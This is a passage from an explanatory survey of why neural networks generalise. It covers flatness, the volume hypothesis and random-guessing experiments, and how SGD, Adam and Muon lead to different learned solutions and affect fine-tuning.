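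Researchers have also designed measures that rescaling doesn't affect. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) tested several of them in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, mostly on Transformers. Sharpness did not correlate well with generalisation, and sharper networks sometimes did better on data unlike their training data. The earlier findings on pretraining and fine-tuning also point in different directions. It looks doubtful that flatness causes generalisation in general, and the dispute has moved to when flatness is a useful predictor.

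### How far the theorems reach into deep networks

Few of these results cover the networks that engineers use. The maximum-margin result covers the most, since Vardi describes an extension of it to deep ReLU networks in which multiplying every weight by a number c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. These networks can have convolutional layers, but not residual connections or a constant b beyond the first layer, so the extension doesn't cover Transformers.

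This result is also weaker than the linear theorem. Once the loss is low enough, the direction of the weights approaches a point that meets the necessary conditions for a maximum margin, but that point may not have the largest margin, even among nearby points. The margin is also measured relative to the size of all the network's weights, which makes it harder to interpret than distance from a boundary. *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) cites experiments in which margins kept growing after networks had fitted handwritten digits and CIFAR-10.

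Staged learning has been proved only in part. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025) studied the first stage, in which a deep network's weights start tiny and move away from zero. In the direction where they escape fastest, one pattern dominates each of the deeper layers. In layer 16, for example, it is at least twice as strong as any other. They suggest that later stages follow the same scheme but don't prove it.

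Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD Learning on Neural Networks*, studied rules that depend on only a few of the inputs. They conjecture that training time depends on the largest number of new inputs the network must learn at once, which they call the leap. If inputs are +1 or −1, the product x₁x₂x₃, a form of parity, has a leap of 3. The sum x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ contains the same product but has a leap of 1, because each term introduces one new input. With 100 inputs, the conjectured training times are on the order of a million for the product and ten thousand for the sum. A network may therefore learn a complicated term quickly if the rule also contains simpler terms that build up to it. They proved a version of the conjecture for two-layer networks trained with a modified form of SGD on one class of functions.

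A general formula for what gradient descent minimises may not exist. Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that, when a model is a product of two matrices initialised very close to zero, training finds the solution with the smallest sum of singular values. Later work refuted this, and gradient descent seems to behave more like a rough search for low-rank solutions. For a single ReLU neuron trained on squared error, theorists have proved that no function of the weights alone, except a trivial one, correctly predicts which exact fit training will reach.

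## Would weights found by random guessing generalise as well as trained ones?

Researchers can test how much gradient descent's bias matters by finding weights without it, even if they have no formula for that bias. The simplest method, guess and check, draws random weights repeatedly until the network fits the training data. The data only rule out guesses that don't fit, so if some of the functions that fit turn up more often than others, the difference comes from model bias.

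Suppose random weights produce the oatmeal rule "hot" 4% of the time, and each of the other seven rules that fit the tasted bowls 0.5% of the time. Then 7.5% of guesses fit, and 53% of those give "hot". In general,

P(f | data) = P(f) / P(data)

where P(f) is the probability that random weights produce a function f that fits, and P(data) is the total probability of all the functions that fit. This is Bayes' rule, with the untrained network as the prior.

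The two-weight model, which fits whenever w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, shows how guessing can differ from training. Gradient descent from zero always reaches (1, 2) and predicts 1 for the input (1, 0). If we instead draw both weights from a standard normal distribution and keep the pairs that fit almost exactly, their average is also (1, 2). But the pairs are spread along the line of solutions, and about a third of them predict less than 0.1 or more than 1.9 for that input.

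### The volume hypothesis

The volume hypothesis is that, among weights that fit the training data, those that generalise well fill far more of weight space than those that do not. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) defines volume as the probability that guess and check finds a given set of weights. If the hypothesis is true, almost any method of fitting the training data should find weights that generalise, and gradient descent's bias towards particular solutions is secondary.

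Wu, Zhu and E (2017), in *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning*, made the related claim that good solutions have much larger basins of attraction than poor ones. A solution's basin of attraction is the set of starting weights from which training reaches it. The size of this set depends on the training procedure, so their claim mixes algorithm bias with model bias.

Networks with random weights tend to compute simple functions, which gives some reason to believe the volume hypothesis. This preference also suggests that the hypothesis should fail when the true rule is something like parity, because most random weights that fit the training data will probably compute a simpler, wrong function. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) treat the hypothesis as a consequence of simplicity bias, since generalisation also depends on the test data.

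### SGD as an approximate Bayesian sampler

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues asked whether SGD reaches each function about as often as guess and check would. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, using 10,000 images from the MNIST collection. They did this a million times, stopping each run once the network made no training errors, and recorded its answers on 100 test images. Each list of 100 answers counted as one function, so there were 2¹⁰⁰ possible functions, or about 10³⁰.

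Guessing weights that fit 10,000 images would take far too long, so the team estimated the guessing probabilities with a Gaussian process, which describes random networks of infinite width.

The probabilities of functions under SGD agreed closely with those estimated for random guessing. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods, and their probabilities usually agreed to within a factor of ten. On average, SGD got 1.88% of the test images wrong, compared with an estimated 1.61% for random guessing. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement with Adam and other optimisers, with convolutional networks, and with an LSTM that classified film reviews. They concluded that SGD behaves roughly like a Bayesian sampler, and that the architecture is the main reason networks generalise.

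The comparison relies on an infinite-width approximation, and real networks may behave differently. Its measure of agreement is also a weakness. Both methods were about 98% accurate, so the probable functions were those with only a few errors, and the team found that errors on different images were nearly independent. Much of the agreement may therefore mean only that both methods tended to misclassify the same images, which could be true of many good classifiers.

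### Guessing with a handful of examples

Chiang et al. (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, ran guess and check. With few training examples, guess and check and another search method that doesn't use slopes both had test accuracy comparable to that of SGD. This looked like direct support for the volume hypothesis.

Experiments that guess weights at random can only use small training sets. A function that labels images yes or no at random gets all n labels right with probability 1/2ⁿ, which is one in 65,536 for 16 images and about one in 4.3 billion for 32. Random networks don't follow this formula exactly, but the number of guesses needed still grows exponentially with the number of images.

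Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and traced the result to the starting weights. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network, to distinguish the digits 0 and 7, and for each method collected 2,000 networks that fit 16 training images. When they drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1, as Chiang et al. had done, SGD scored 83.6% and guessing 82.8%. With the standard Kaiming initialisation, which scales the weights to suit the size of each layer, SGD scored 96.3%, while guessing did not improve.

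The larger initial weights had limited SGD because they produce large outputs. Once the network classified all 16 images correctly, its loss was already close to zero and the gradients were tiny, so training almost stopped. When it started from smaller weights, SGD continued to change them and moved the boundary between the classes further from the training images. The size of the weights doesn't affect guessing, because multiplying a layer's weights by a positive number scales this network's outputs without changing which class scores higher.

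This experiment separates the starting weights' effect on how probable each classification is before training from their effect on the path of training, which usually occur together. Changing the scale of the weights did not affect those probabilities, but it changed SGD's test accuracy by almost 13 points. The whole change must therefore come from the path of training.

Peleg and Hein also started SGD from weights that guess and check had found. These networks already fitted the data perfectly, but further training improved their test accuracy in almost every case. At least with this little data, a typical network that fits the data generalises clearly worse than the one SGD finds.

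### Width and depth

Peleg and Hein then varied the width of three kinds of network, with training sets of up to 32 digits or 24 CIFAR-10 photographs. Wider networks generalised better when trained by SGD, but networks found by guessing generalised about equally well at every width. The probability that a guess fitted the data didn't change with width either. They concluded that the benefit of width comes from SGD. Teney and colleagues found that width doesn't make random networks simpler, which supports this conclusion.

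Adding layers made networks with randomly guessed weights generalise worse, while networks trained with SGD generalised about as well as before or also got worse. Peleg and Hein attribute this to the architecture, though they don't claim that depth is harmful when data are plentiful.

Chiang et al. reported that networks found by random guessing generalise better when they are wider. They divided each network's outputs by a measure of the size of its weights, then compared networks with similar losses. When Peleg and Hein divided instead by how steeply the output changes with the input, the trend reversed. Peleg and Hein's main conclusion is more secure than either comparison because it is based on plain test accuracy.

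Alexander and colleagues looked for an answer that didn't depend on such choices. They studied matrix factorisation, in which a network multiplies several tables of weights to reconstruct a hidden table from partial information. The hidden table has low rank, which means that every row is a combination of the same few rows. In a table of rank one, for example, every row is a multiple of a single row. If the first row is (1, 2) and the second starts with 3, the second row's other entry must be 6.

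They proved that guessing gets worse as the network gets wider, until it does no better than weights drawn without looking at the data. In the two-layer case, this happens because each entry of the product is a sum of many random terms. As the number of terms grows, the entries behave like independent draws from a bell curve, so knowing that three entries are 1, 2 and 3 gives no information about the fourth. Earlier proofs show that gradient descent can generalise well on this kind of problem, so here it provably beats guessing.

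Depth has the opposite effect. Alexander and colleagues proved that, with linear layers and suitably rescaled weights, guessing generalises better as depth increases, until it generalises perfectly. A single pattern tends to dominate the product of many random matrices, which biases deep networks towards low rank.

These theorems are compatible with the LeNet results, because the width theorem requires activations that are symmetric about zero, such as tanh, which excludes ReLU, and the depth theorem covers only linear networks. But they rule out a universal answer, so whether guessing can replace gradient descent depends on the architecture and on whether its bias suits the problem.

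### Counting the fits

Researchers can study larger datasets by estimating how common good and bad fits are instead of waiting for a lucky guess. Physicists have methods for this because they often need to count the arrangements of atoms that have a given energy. They call the logarithm of this count the entropy.

*Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Zhang, 2022) applied one of these methods to a small network that classified points on a spiral. The most common fits had very high test accuracy, which increased with depth. *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to four tasks. Typical networks with low training loss generally did better on new data than networks trained by SGD and similar methods. The advantage was larger in narrow networks, and in one task it disappeared once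 the network was wide enough.

Typical fits also generalised better than trained ones in two studies of grokking, in which a network fits its training data long before it generalises. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* reports that gradient-based optimisers can get stuck in fits that generalise badly, and that typical fits have a larger advantage in grokking than in the earlier tasks. In *The Grokked Illusion* (2026), networks first learned modular arithmetic and then memorised noisy data. Typical networks kept about 95% test accuracy on the arithmetic, while AdamW-trained ones fell to about 75%.

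Pakman and colleagues suggested that the results conflict because the datasets differ in size. Peleg and Hein had used at most 32 training examples, while Yang and colleagues had used much larger training sets. Pakman's group therefore tested training sets of 30, 300 and 600 examples. They used binary networks, in which every weight is either +1 or −1. Their base network had 75,958 weights, so there were 2⁷⁵⁹⁵⁸ possible settings.

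They wanted to know g(A, Q), the number of settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. This number is called the density of states. To estimate it, they used the Wang–Landau algorithm, which wanders through the settings by flipping a few weights at a time and accepts each move with probability

min(1, g(current) / g(proposed))

where g is the estimate so far. If the algorithm estimates that 70% test accuracy is a thousand times as common as 80%, it accepts a move from 80% to 70% only once in a thousand tries, but always accepts the reverse. Each visit to a pair of accuracies raises the estimate for that pair, which discourages further visits. When the walk spends about equal time at every pair, the estimates are roughly right, and the algorithm repeats the process with smaller corrections. The longest run took 645 hours, with nearly a billion steps for each of several parallel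 walks.

The table gives test accuracy in per cent. "Guessing" is the most common test accuracy among networks that fit every training image. The deeper network has an extra convolutional layer, and the wider one has twice as many neurons in its hidden fully connected layer. Fashion-MNIST consists of small pictures of clothing.

| Dataset | Network | Training images | Guessing | Gradient, all images at once | Gradient, small batches |
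|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Base | 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 55.9 |
| MNIST | Base | 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 78.3 |
| MNIST | Base | 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 81.7 |
| MNIST | Deeper | 30 | 29.5 | 55.2 | 46.2 |
| MNIST | Deeper | 300 | 70.5 | 78.8 | 77.0 |
| MNIST | Deeper | 600 | 72.9 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| MNIST | Wider | 30 | 30.9 | 59.5 | 58.0 |
| MNIST | Wider | 300 | 68.7 | 84.1 | 83.6 |
| MNIST | Wider | 600 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 87.3 |
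| Fashion-MNIST | Base | 30 | 31.7 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Base | 300 | 62.1 | 76.5 | 69.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Base | 600 | 67.3 | 76.4 | 75.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Deeper | 30 | 32.4 | 53.6 | 49.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Deeper | 300 | 61.5 | 72.8 | 67.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Deeper | 600 | 65.6 | 71.0 | 72.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Wider | 30 | 33.4 | 61.2 | 59.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Wider | 300 | 62.0 | 77.5 | 76.9 |
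| Fashion-MNIST | Wider | 600 | 68.1 | 79.6 | 79.8 |

Gradient training did better than guessing in every comparison, but its lead generally shrank as the data grew. With full-batch training, the base network's lead on MNIST fell from 30.2 points with 30 images to 13.5 with 600. Every lead fell between 30 and 300 images. Between 300 and 600, four of the twelve leads grew: both leads for the deeper network on MNIST, and the small-batch leads for the base and deeper networks on Fashion-MNIST. Three of these increases were about a point or less, and they may all be noise, since the gradient results often varied by several points between runs.

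With ten categories, a learner with no inductive bias would score about 10%. For the base network on MNIST, randomly guessed weights score 18.5 points above chance with 30 images, and gradient training adds another 30.2. With 600 images, guessed weights score 65 points above chance and gradient training adds 13.5. On this measure, model bias accounts for most of the improvement over chance once there are a few hundred images.

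The lead in percentage points understates guessing's disadvantage, though, because it tends to shrink as both methods approach 100% accuracy. With 30 images, the same network makes 1.7 times as many errors with guessing as with full-batch gradient training, and with 600 images it makes 2.2 times as many. This ratio grew for all three networks on MNIST and fell for all three on Fashion-MNIST. In every case, full-batch training on 300 images was also more accurate than guessing with 600.

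Small batches usually did worse than using all the images at once, so the noise in SGD doesn't explain the gradient method's lead. However, that method was BinaryConnect combined with Adam rather than plain gradient descent. BinaryConnect keeps an adjustable real number for each binary weight.

Dataset size may not fully explain why the earlier studies disagree. Yang and colleagues found that typical fits generally generalised better than trained networks, while Pakman and colleagues found that guessing did worse than training at every dataset size they tested. The studies also used different networks, types of weights and training methods, any of which could contribute to the disagreement.

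### Why more data should help guessing

*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) proved that random fits can generalise in ReLU networks with continuous weights. Suppose a small network of width w and depth d could explain the data, but engineers use a larger one of width W and depth D. A random fit to n examples then has an error of at most about wdWD/n, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

The larger network can contain the smaller one in a huge number of ways. If the weights leading out of a spare neuron are close to zero, the weights leading into it can take almost any value. Every solution for the smaller network therefore corresponds to a large region of weights in the larger one.

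If w = 10, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, then wdWD is 300,000, while the large network has about nine million weights. The bound can therefore become useful with far fewer examples than weights. But it gets weaker as W grows, so it gives no reason to expect width to help guessing. It also doesn't show that guessing generalises as well as gradient descent.

Madhow and Wang also consider the case where a fraction ε of the labels is wrong. The error is then at most roughly W × ε, again ignoring constants and logarithms. For a network 1,000 neurons wide, this bound guarantees little unless fewer than one label in a thousand is wrong.

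### How rare is a trained network?

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) estimates the chance that random starting weights would behave almost the same as a trained language model. Scherlis and Belrose started from the trained weights of Pythia 31M, a model with about 31 million parameters, and measured how far they could move in random directions before the model's predictions changed noticeably. They used these distances to estimate the volume of the region in which the model behaves almost the same. The chance that random starting weights land in that region is about one in 10^360,000,000.

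That isn't evidence against the volume hypothesis, which compares good fits with bad ones and doesn't require either to be common. A more relevant test used two versions of an image network with 3.4 million parameters. One was trained normally, and the other was also trained to do badly on a separate set of images. The second filled a smaller volume, as the hypothesis predicts. Scherlis and Belrose don't know how accurate their estimates are, and their basic method tends to underestimate volumes.

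They also distinguish two versions of the hypothesis. In the strong version, which they think is probably false for real networks, training draws weights exactly as a Bayesian sampler would. In the weaker version, training reaches each region of good fits in proportion to its volume, but doesn't have to sample evenly within it.

Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) found in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* that the solutions that generalise best can fill very little volume. They trained networks on sets ranging from 60 MNIST images to all 60,000. The weights learned from the full set also fit the 60 images, so they were a solution to the smaller problem too. But training on the 60 images gave 67.5% test accuracy, against 97.7% with the full set. When the loss was measured on those 60 images alone, the full-set solution was sharp and had a much smaller region of low loss around it than the solution trained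 on them.

This supports the idea that gradient descent tends to find solutions with large volumes, but it undermines the idea that those solutions generalise best. As Fan and colleagues added data, the regions around poor solutions shrank faster, until a solution that had been relatively small became the largest. In image classification, this pattern held at every dataset size. On a spiral task and modular arithmetic, training sometimes found solutions with smaller volumes than the alternatives. The team suggests that many small regions may add up to a large total volume, which their method doesn't measure.

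### From small networks to language models

Pakman and colleagues tested networks with at most about 150,000 binary weights, on at most 600 training images. Large language models don't normally fit their data exactly, so applying the hypothesis to them would require comparing randomly guessed and trained weights with equally low loss.

The strong version already looks doubtful in that form. If AdamW and Nexus both sampled fairly from all the weights with a given loss, the models they produced should have similar abilities on average. Chen and colleagues trained models with both, and the models had nearly equal losses but clearly different scores in school mathematics. The average gap across all their tests was much smaller, so a rougher version of the hypothesis could still hold.

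The trend as the amount of data changes may be more useful than the exact scores. If it extends to language models, algorithm bias should matter least for common phrases and most for rare subjects such as farriers. No experiment has tested this by guessing weights, and the estimate for Pythia 31M suggests that none will.

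## Does the choice of optimiser change what a model learns?

Gradient training adds a bias that random guessing lacks, and this bias may depend on the optimiser. Most theorems about gradient descent cover its simplest form, which developers of large language models rarely use. They use Adam and Muon, which compute different steps from the same gradients.

### Three update rules

The weights between two layers form a table, or matrix, W. Let G be the matrix of slopes estimated from one batch of examples. SGD subtracts a multiple of it:

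W ← W − ηG

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight: M, the average of its recent slopes, and V, the average of their squares. It then divides one by the square root of the other:

W ← W − η M / (√V + ε)

The tiny number ε prevents division by zero. If Adam used only the latest batch, M/√V would be G/|G|, which is +1 for a positive slope and −1 for a negative one. Theorists therefore often replace Adam with sign descent, in which every weight moves by the same amount and the slope determines only the direction.

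Muon works on the whole matrix. Any matrix is a sum of independent patterns, each with a strength (its singular value), like the patterns in Saxe and colleagues' two-layer networks. Muon takes a running average of the slopes, keeps its patterns and sets all their strengths to 1. If the average is M = PΣQᵀ, where P and Q hold the patterns and Σ their strengths, the update is

W ← W − η PQᵀ

Suppose the slopes for four weights form a matrix with 2.5 and 1.5 in the first row and 1.5 and 2.5 in the second. This matrix contains two patterns. One has strength 4 and moves all four weights together. The other has strength 1 and moves the two diagonal weights one way and the other two the opposite way. The table shows the steps before multiplication by η, ignoring running averages.

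| Optimiser | First row | Second row | Strong pattern | Weak pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 2.5, 1.5 | 1.5, 2.5 | 4 | 1 |
| Sign descent | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Muon | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |

*Adam symmetry theorem* (Dereich, Do and colleagues, 2026) lists the optimisers behind prominent language models. Many developers don't disclose theirs, but every disclosed optimiser is a variant of Adam, AdamW or Muon. SGD is missing from the list because large language models become unstable when trained with it. *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (Shen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives Kimi K2, GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.8-Flash as examples of the move to Muon and similar methods. Even these models usually use Adam for some parameters, such as the token embeddings.

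### Which solutions each optimiser prefers

In the two-weight model that fits whenever w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, gradient descent from zero reaches (1, 2). Sign descent ignores the sizes of the slopes, so both weights rise at the same rate until 3w = 5, and training stops at (5/3, 5/3). This solution has the smallest maximum weight, 1.67, compared with 2 for (1, 2) and 2.5 for (0, 2.5). For the input (1, 0), it predicts 1.67, while gradient descent's solution predicts 1.

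In *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026) studied models with any number of inputs and outputs and a single training example. They proved that sign descent, starting from zero and taking gradually smaller steps, finds the solution with the smallest max norm (the size of a matrix's largest entry). They also proved that a simplified Muon finds the solution with the smallest spectral norm (a matrix's largest singular value).

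For the two-weight model, Muon reaches the same solution as gradient descent, (1, 2), because the slopes from one example contain only one pattern, so there is nothing for Muon to even out. The theorem therefore distinguishes Muon from Adam but not from SGD. Qu and colleagues also cite proofs that, in classification, Adam approaches the largest margin relative to the max norm and Muon approaches the largest margin relative to the spectral norm.

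Weight decay turns these preferences into limits. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) explain in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* that if training converges with weight decay λ, no weight exceeds 1/λ in magnitude under AdamW, and no singular value of a weight matrix exceeds 1/λ under Muon. Many solutions can satisfy either limit, so the limits alone don't show that the two optimisers reach different solutions. But they also constructed a small ReLU network in which AdamW and Muon both reach zero loss, and no path of zero loss connects the two solutions.

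The difference also appears in language models. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, trained GPT-2 with each optimiser and measured the stable rank of its weight matrices, which is roughly the number of patterns with substantial strength. The stable rank averaged 66 with AdamW and 115 with Muon. We would expect it to be higher with Muon if Muon gives weak patterns as large a step as strong ones.

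### Learning everything at once

With gradient descent, a two-layer linear network learns the patterns in its data one after another, strongest first. Dragutinović and colleagues compare this with a simplified version of Muon that keeps no running average of gradients. With this optimiser, each pattern's weight grows at the same constant rate in both layers. A pattern's learned strength is the product of its weights in the two layers, so it grows in proportion to t², where t is training time, until it reaches the true strength s after a time proportional to √s.

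In the earlier example with patterns of strength 4 and 1, suppose Muon grows each layer by 1 per unit of time. At time 1, the network has learned all of the weak pattern and a quarter of the strong one, which it finishes learning at time 2. Muon is faster than gradient descent because it doesn't slow down at the saddle points between stages, but it also skips the simpler solutions that gradient descent reaches on the way. Dragutinović and colleagues proved a similar result for simplified attention, where gradient descent brings the heads into use one at a time and simplified Muon trains them all together.

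Whether the choice of optimiser matters depends on the patterns in the data. Researchers tested this with a spurious feature, which predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere. They added one bright pixel to every handwritten digit in MNIST, in a position that depended on the digit, so a network could use either the digit's shape or the pixel to predict the label. They trained small convolutional networks with either SGD or full Muon, then tested them on plain digits and on digits with the wrong pixel, such as a 7 with the pixel for 6.

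The SGD network relied on the digit alone for much longer. By the end of training, when the digit and the pixel indicated different answers, it followed the digit more often, while the Muon network followed the pixel more often. Both networks had learned both features, since a simple classifier trained on the last hidden layer of either one could recover the digit and the pixel. The optimiser had therefore changed how much weight each feature got in the answer.

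The result reversed when the researchers made the pixel brighter. SGD learns the stronger pattern first, which is the digit when the pixel is dim and the pixel when it is bright. Muon learns the two more evenly, so it is the safer choice when the pixel is bright. The same reversal occurred when only 90% or 95% of the training images had the pixel. Earlier work claimed that SGD's simplicity bias makes it worse than Adam or Muon when there are spurious features. That claim now looks true only when the spurious feature is the strongest one.

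The comparison across brightness levels uses each network's best accuracy at any point in training. An engineer who only had images with the pixel couldn't identify that point, so the practical benefit of SGD is probably smaller than the curves suggest.

### Seven inputs and seven outputs

In their second test, Dragutinović and colleagues examine whether a network finds a rule that several tasks share. The network must map each of the numbers 1 to 4 to a particular output vector. There are seven input domains, each with its own code for the numbers, and seven output domains. One could think of the domains as text, images and sound. Each domain has its own layer of weights, but they all connect through one shared hidden layer.

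There are 7 × 7 = 49 routes from an input to an output. Training covered only 14 of them, which linked each input domain to the output domain with the same number and to the next one along. The networks trained with SGD and simplified Muon both fitted these 14 perfectly. The SGD network also gave the right answers on the other 35 routes, but the simplified Muon network got most of them wrong. Its hidden layer used many more patterns than the four the task requires, which suggests it had memorised the routes separately.

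When a pattern serves all the routes, each route adds to its slope, so under gradient descent it grows much faster than a pattern that serves only one. Muon removes this advantage by resetting all the strengths to 1. The kind of solution the model learns then depends on other things, such as the random starting weights.

In a third experiment, a small Transformer learned to count around a circle of eight numbers in fixed skips. With a skip of 3, for example, the sequence runs 1, 4, 7, 2, 5. After training on skips of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, the SGD model handled the unseen skip of −2 almost as well as the skip of 2. The models trained with Muon, Adam and AdamW did badly on it.

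This last result is fragile. SGD's advantage disappeared when the team replaced squared error with cross-entropy, added layer normalisation, or added fully connected layers after attention. Typical language models have all three. The experiments are good evidence that Muon can miss shared structure, but they give little reason to think that SGD would find it in a full-size language model, even if SGD could train one.

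### When even learning helps

In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two image classifiers and two sizes of GPT-2 with different optimisers. They then tested the models on images with noise, blur, weather effects or digital distortion, and on text with typing errors. Muon had the best average result for all four models, although SGD did slightly better on blurred and digitally distorted images for one classifier, a convolutional network.

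Features learned with Muon also transferred better to new tasks. The team froze each image classifier and trained only a new final layer to recognise satellite scenes, foods, flowers or cars. Muon matched or beat SGD and Adam in all eight comparisons. SGD did better than Adam with the convolutional network but worse with the Transformer, so the architecture affects which optimiser works well.

The table gives two measurements of the image Transformer. The margin is the correct category's score minus the highest score among the other categories, measured at the last layer on damaged images. The effective rank is roughly the number of independent directions in the network's internal activity, averaged over layers.

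| Optimiser | Margin | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 2.74 | 3.39 |
| Adam | 3.13 | 1.86 |
| Muon | 3.29 | 6.88 |

Ruan and colleagues gave every optimiser the same training budget. Muon trains faster, so some of its advantage may come from being further along in training rather than from learning different things. Their theory avoids this problem by comparing optimisers at equal loss. It uses a simplified classifier in which each category has one part shared with related categories (beagles and retrievers are both dogs) and one part of its own. Muon learns the two parts more evenly than Adam, which gives it a larger average margin. Both parts are genuine in this model, whereas the pixel in the digit experiment was spurious, so the two papers don't really contradict each other.

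Rare facts are another case where weak patterns are worth learning. In *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on a task in which a few facts were common and most were rare. The models learned the common facts well with either optimiser, but learned the rare ones better with Muon than with Adam. If a weight matrix stores each fact as a separate pattern, common facts produce strong slopes and rare facts produce weak ones, and Muon evens them out.

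To find where Muon's benefit arises, the team used it for some parts of a 160-million-parameter language model and Adam for the rest. After 10,000 steps, the loss was 3.92 with Adam throughout and 3.57 with Muon in all the attention and feed-forward layers. Using Muon only for the matrices that set how much attention each token gets reduced the loss just slightly, to 3.89. Using it only for the feed-forward layers and the attention matrices that pass information on reduced the loss to 3.59, almost the full benefit. Other research has identified these layers and matrices as the parts that store facts.

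Muon should therefore make it easier for a model that has read about only a few farriers to learn that most of them were women, unlike workers in other manual trades. But if those few farriers were unusual, the model would learn a coincidence in its training text more thoroughly.

Liu, Wang and Zhang found signs of this risk. They trained models on a mixture of ordinary text and text with its tokens shuffled, which a model can only memorise. They gave each model 128 tokens and checked whether it produced the correct next token.

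| Optimiser | Training loss | Ordinary text | Shuffled text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 2.310 | 93.4% | 32.9% |
| AdamW | 1.440 | 90.1% | 55.8% |
| Muon | 1.143 | 88.9% | 65.0% |

All three models learned the ordinary text first, but the model trained with Muon began memorising the shuffled text much earlier. Its lower loss came from the shuffled text, since it did worst on the ordinary text. Faster learning alone can't explain this, because a model that was just further along in training should do better on both kinds of text. The test measures recall rather than performance on new text, so it is only indirect evidence about generalisation.

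A weaker simplicity bias can also help with reasoning tasks. In *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization*, Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied sharpness-aware minimisation, which computes the slopes at a nearby point where the loss is higher. They proved that, in a simplified attention model, it learns patterns more evenly than gradient descent. Because the method takes a lot of compute, they imitated its effect by repeating the training examples that a small model had learned late. This raised accuracy on mathematics by up to 18% in relative terms, with AdamW and Muon as the optimisers. The repetition also gives the model more practice on hard problems, which may be a simpler explanation for the gain.

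### Changing optimisers between pretraining and fine-tuning

Qu and colleagues tested whether the best optimiser for fine-tuning a model depends on which one pretrained it, which it wouldn't if optimisers differed only in speed. They used two language models of 561 million parameters, one pretrained with Adam and the other with Muon, and tuned to have similar scores on a set of benchmarks. They fine-tuned each model on Wikipedia articles, separately with each optimiser. The table gives perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) after fine-tuning, as a fraction of its value before. Lower values are better.

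| Fine-tuning | Pretrained with Muon | Pretrained with Adam |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, Muon | 0.716 | 0.719 |
| All weights, Adam | 0.739 | 0.710 |
| LoRA, Muon | 0.719 | 0.723 |
| LoRA, Adam | 0.733 | 0.721 |

When fine-tuning could change all the weights, each model did best with the optimiser used to pretrain it. Switching optimisers made results about 3% worse for the Muon model and 1% worse for the Adam model. The difference can be larger on other tasks. Llama 2, a seven-billion-parameter model pretrained with AdamW, solved 61.7% of the GSM8K problems after fine-tuning on mathematics with Adam, and 57.4% after the same fine-tuning with Muon. On common-sense questions, the choice of optimiser made no real difference.

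The penalty seems to arise because a mismatched optimiser damages what the model learned in pretraining. Models fine-tuned with one needed a smaller step size and did worse as the step size grew. LoRA limits the damage by freezing the pretrained weights and training only a small low-rank addition to them. It cut the penalty by 39% for the Muon model and 78% for the Adam model, and almost eliminated it on GSM8K.

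Liu, Wang and Zhang measured forgetting in GPT-2 as the rise in loss on the original pretraining text. For the same gain on mathematics, coding or instruction following, the model forgot least when it was fine-tuned with the optimiser used in pretraining, whether that was AdamW or Muon. SGD learned the new tasks reasonably well but caused much more forgetting. They suggest that each optimiser shapes the signals passing through the network in its own way. AdamW's signals are sparser, with more of the activity in a few neurons. Further updates from the same optimiser would then disturb those signals less, though their proof of this relies on several approximations.

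They also found that for every model fine-tuned with LoRA, there was a model that had learned as much and forgotten less after having all its weights fine-tuned with the matching optimiser. This fits the results of Qu and colleagues, in which LoRA mostly helped when the optimiser didn't match, and was slightly worse than fine-tuning all the weights when it did.

Using the same optimiser for pretraining and fine-tuning doesn't always make it the best choice overall. Muon gave GPT-2 a clear lead over AdamW on mathematical text before fine-tuning, but the Muon model was slightly behind after each model was fine-tuned with the optimiser used to pretrain it. Ruan and colleagues, however, fine-tuned all their language models with Adam, and those pretrained with Muon still did better on instruction following, so starting from a better pretrained model can evidently outweigh the disadvantage of switching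 optimisers.

### Speed or solutions?

Engineers usually judge optimisers by how quickly they lower the loss. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) traces this habit to convex problems, where the loss is shaped like a bowl. If the bowl has a single lowest point, every sound optimiser ends there and only the speed differs. The loss of a large neural network isn't convex, but these networks train so reliably that researchers came to treat it as if it were, and to assume that good minima are all much alike.

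Pascanu and colleagues argue that researchers should design optimisers to produce particular kinds of solution, such as ones with sparse weights or ones that resist forgetting. They add that the range of functions an architecture can represent can mislead engineers who are choosing a model, because the optimiser determines which of those functions training can reach. Transformers' trouble with parity may be an example. A practical argument for working on optimisers is that a model's architecture is hard to redesign after pretraining, whereas anyone who fine-tunes the model can choose a different optimiser.

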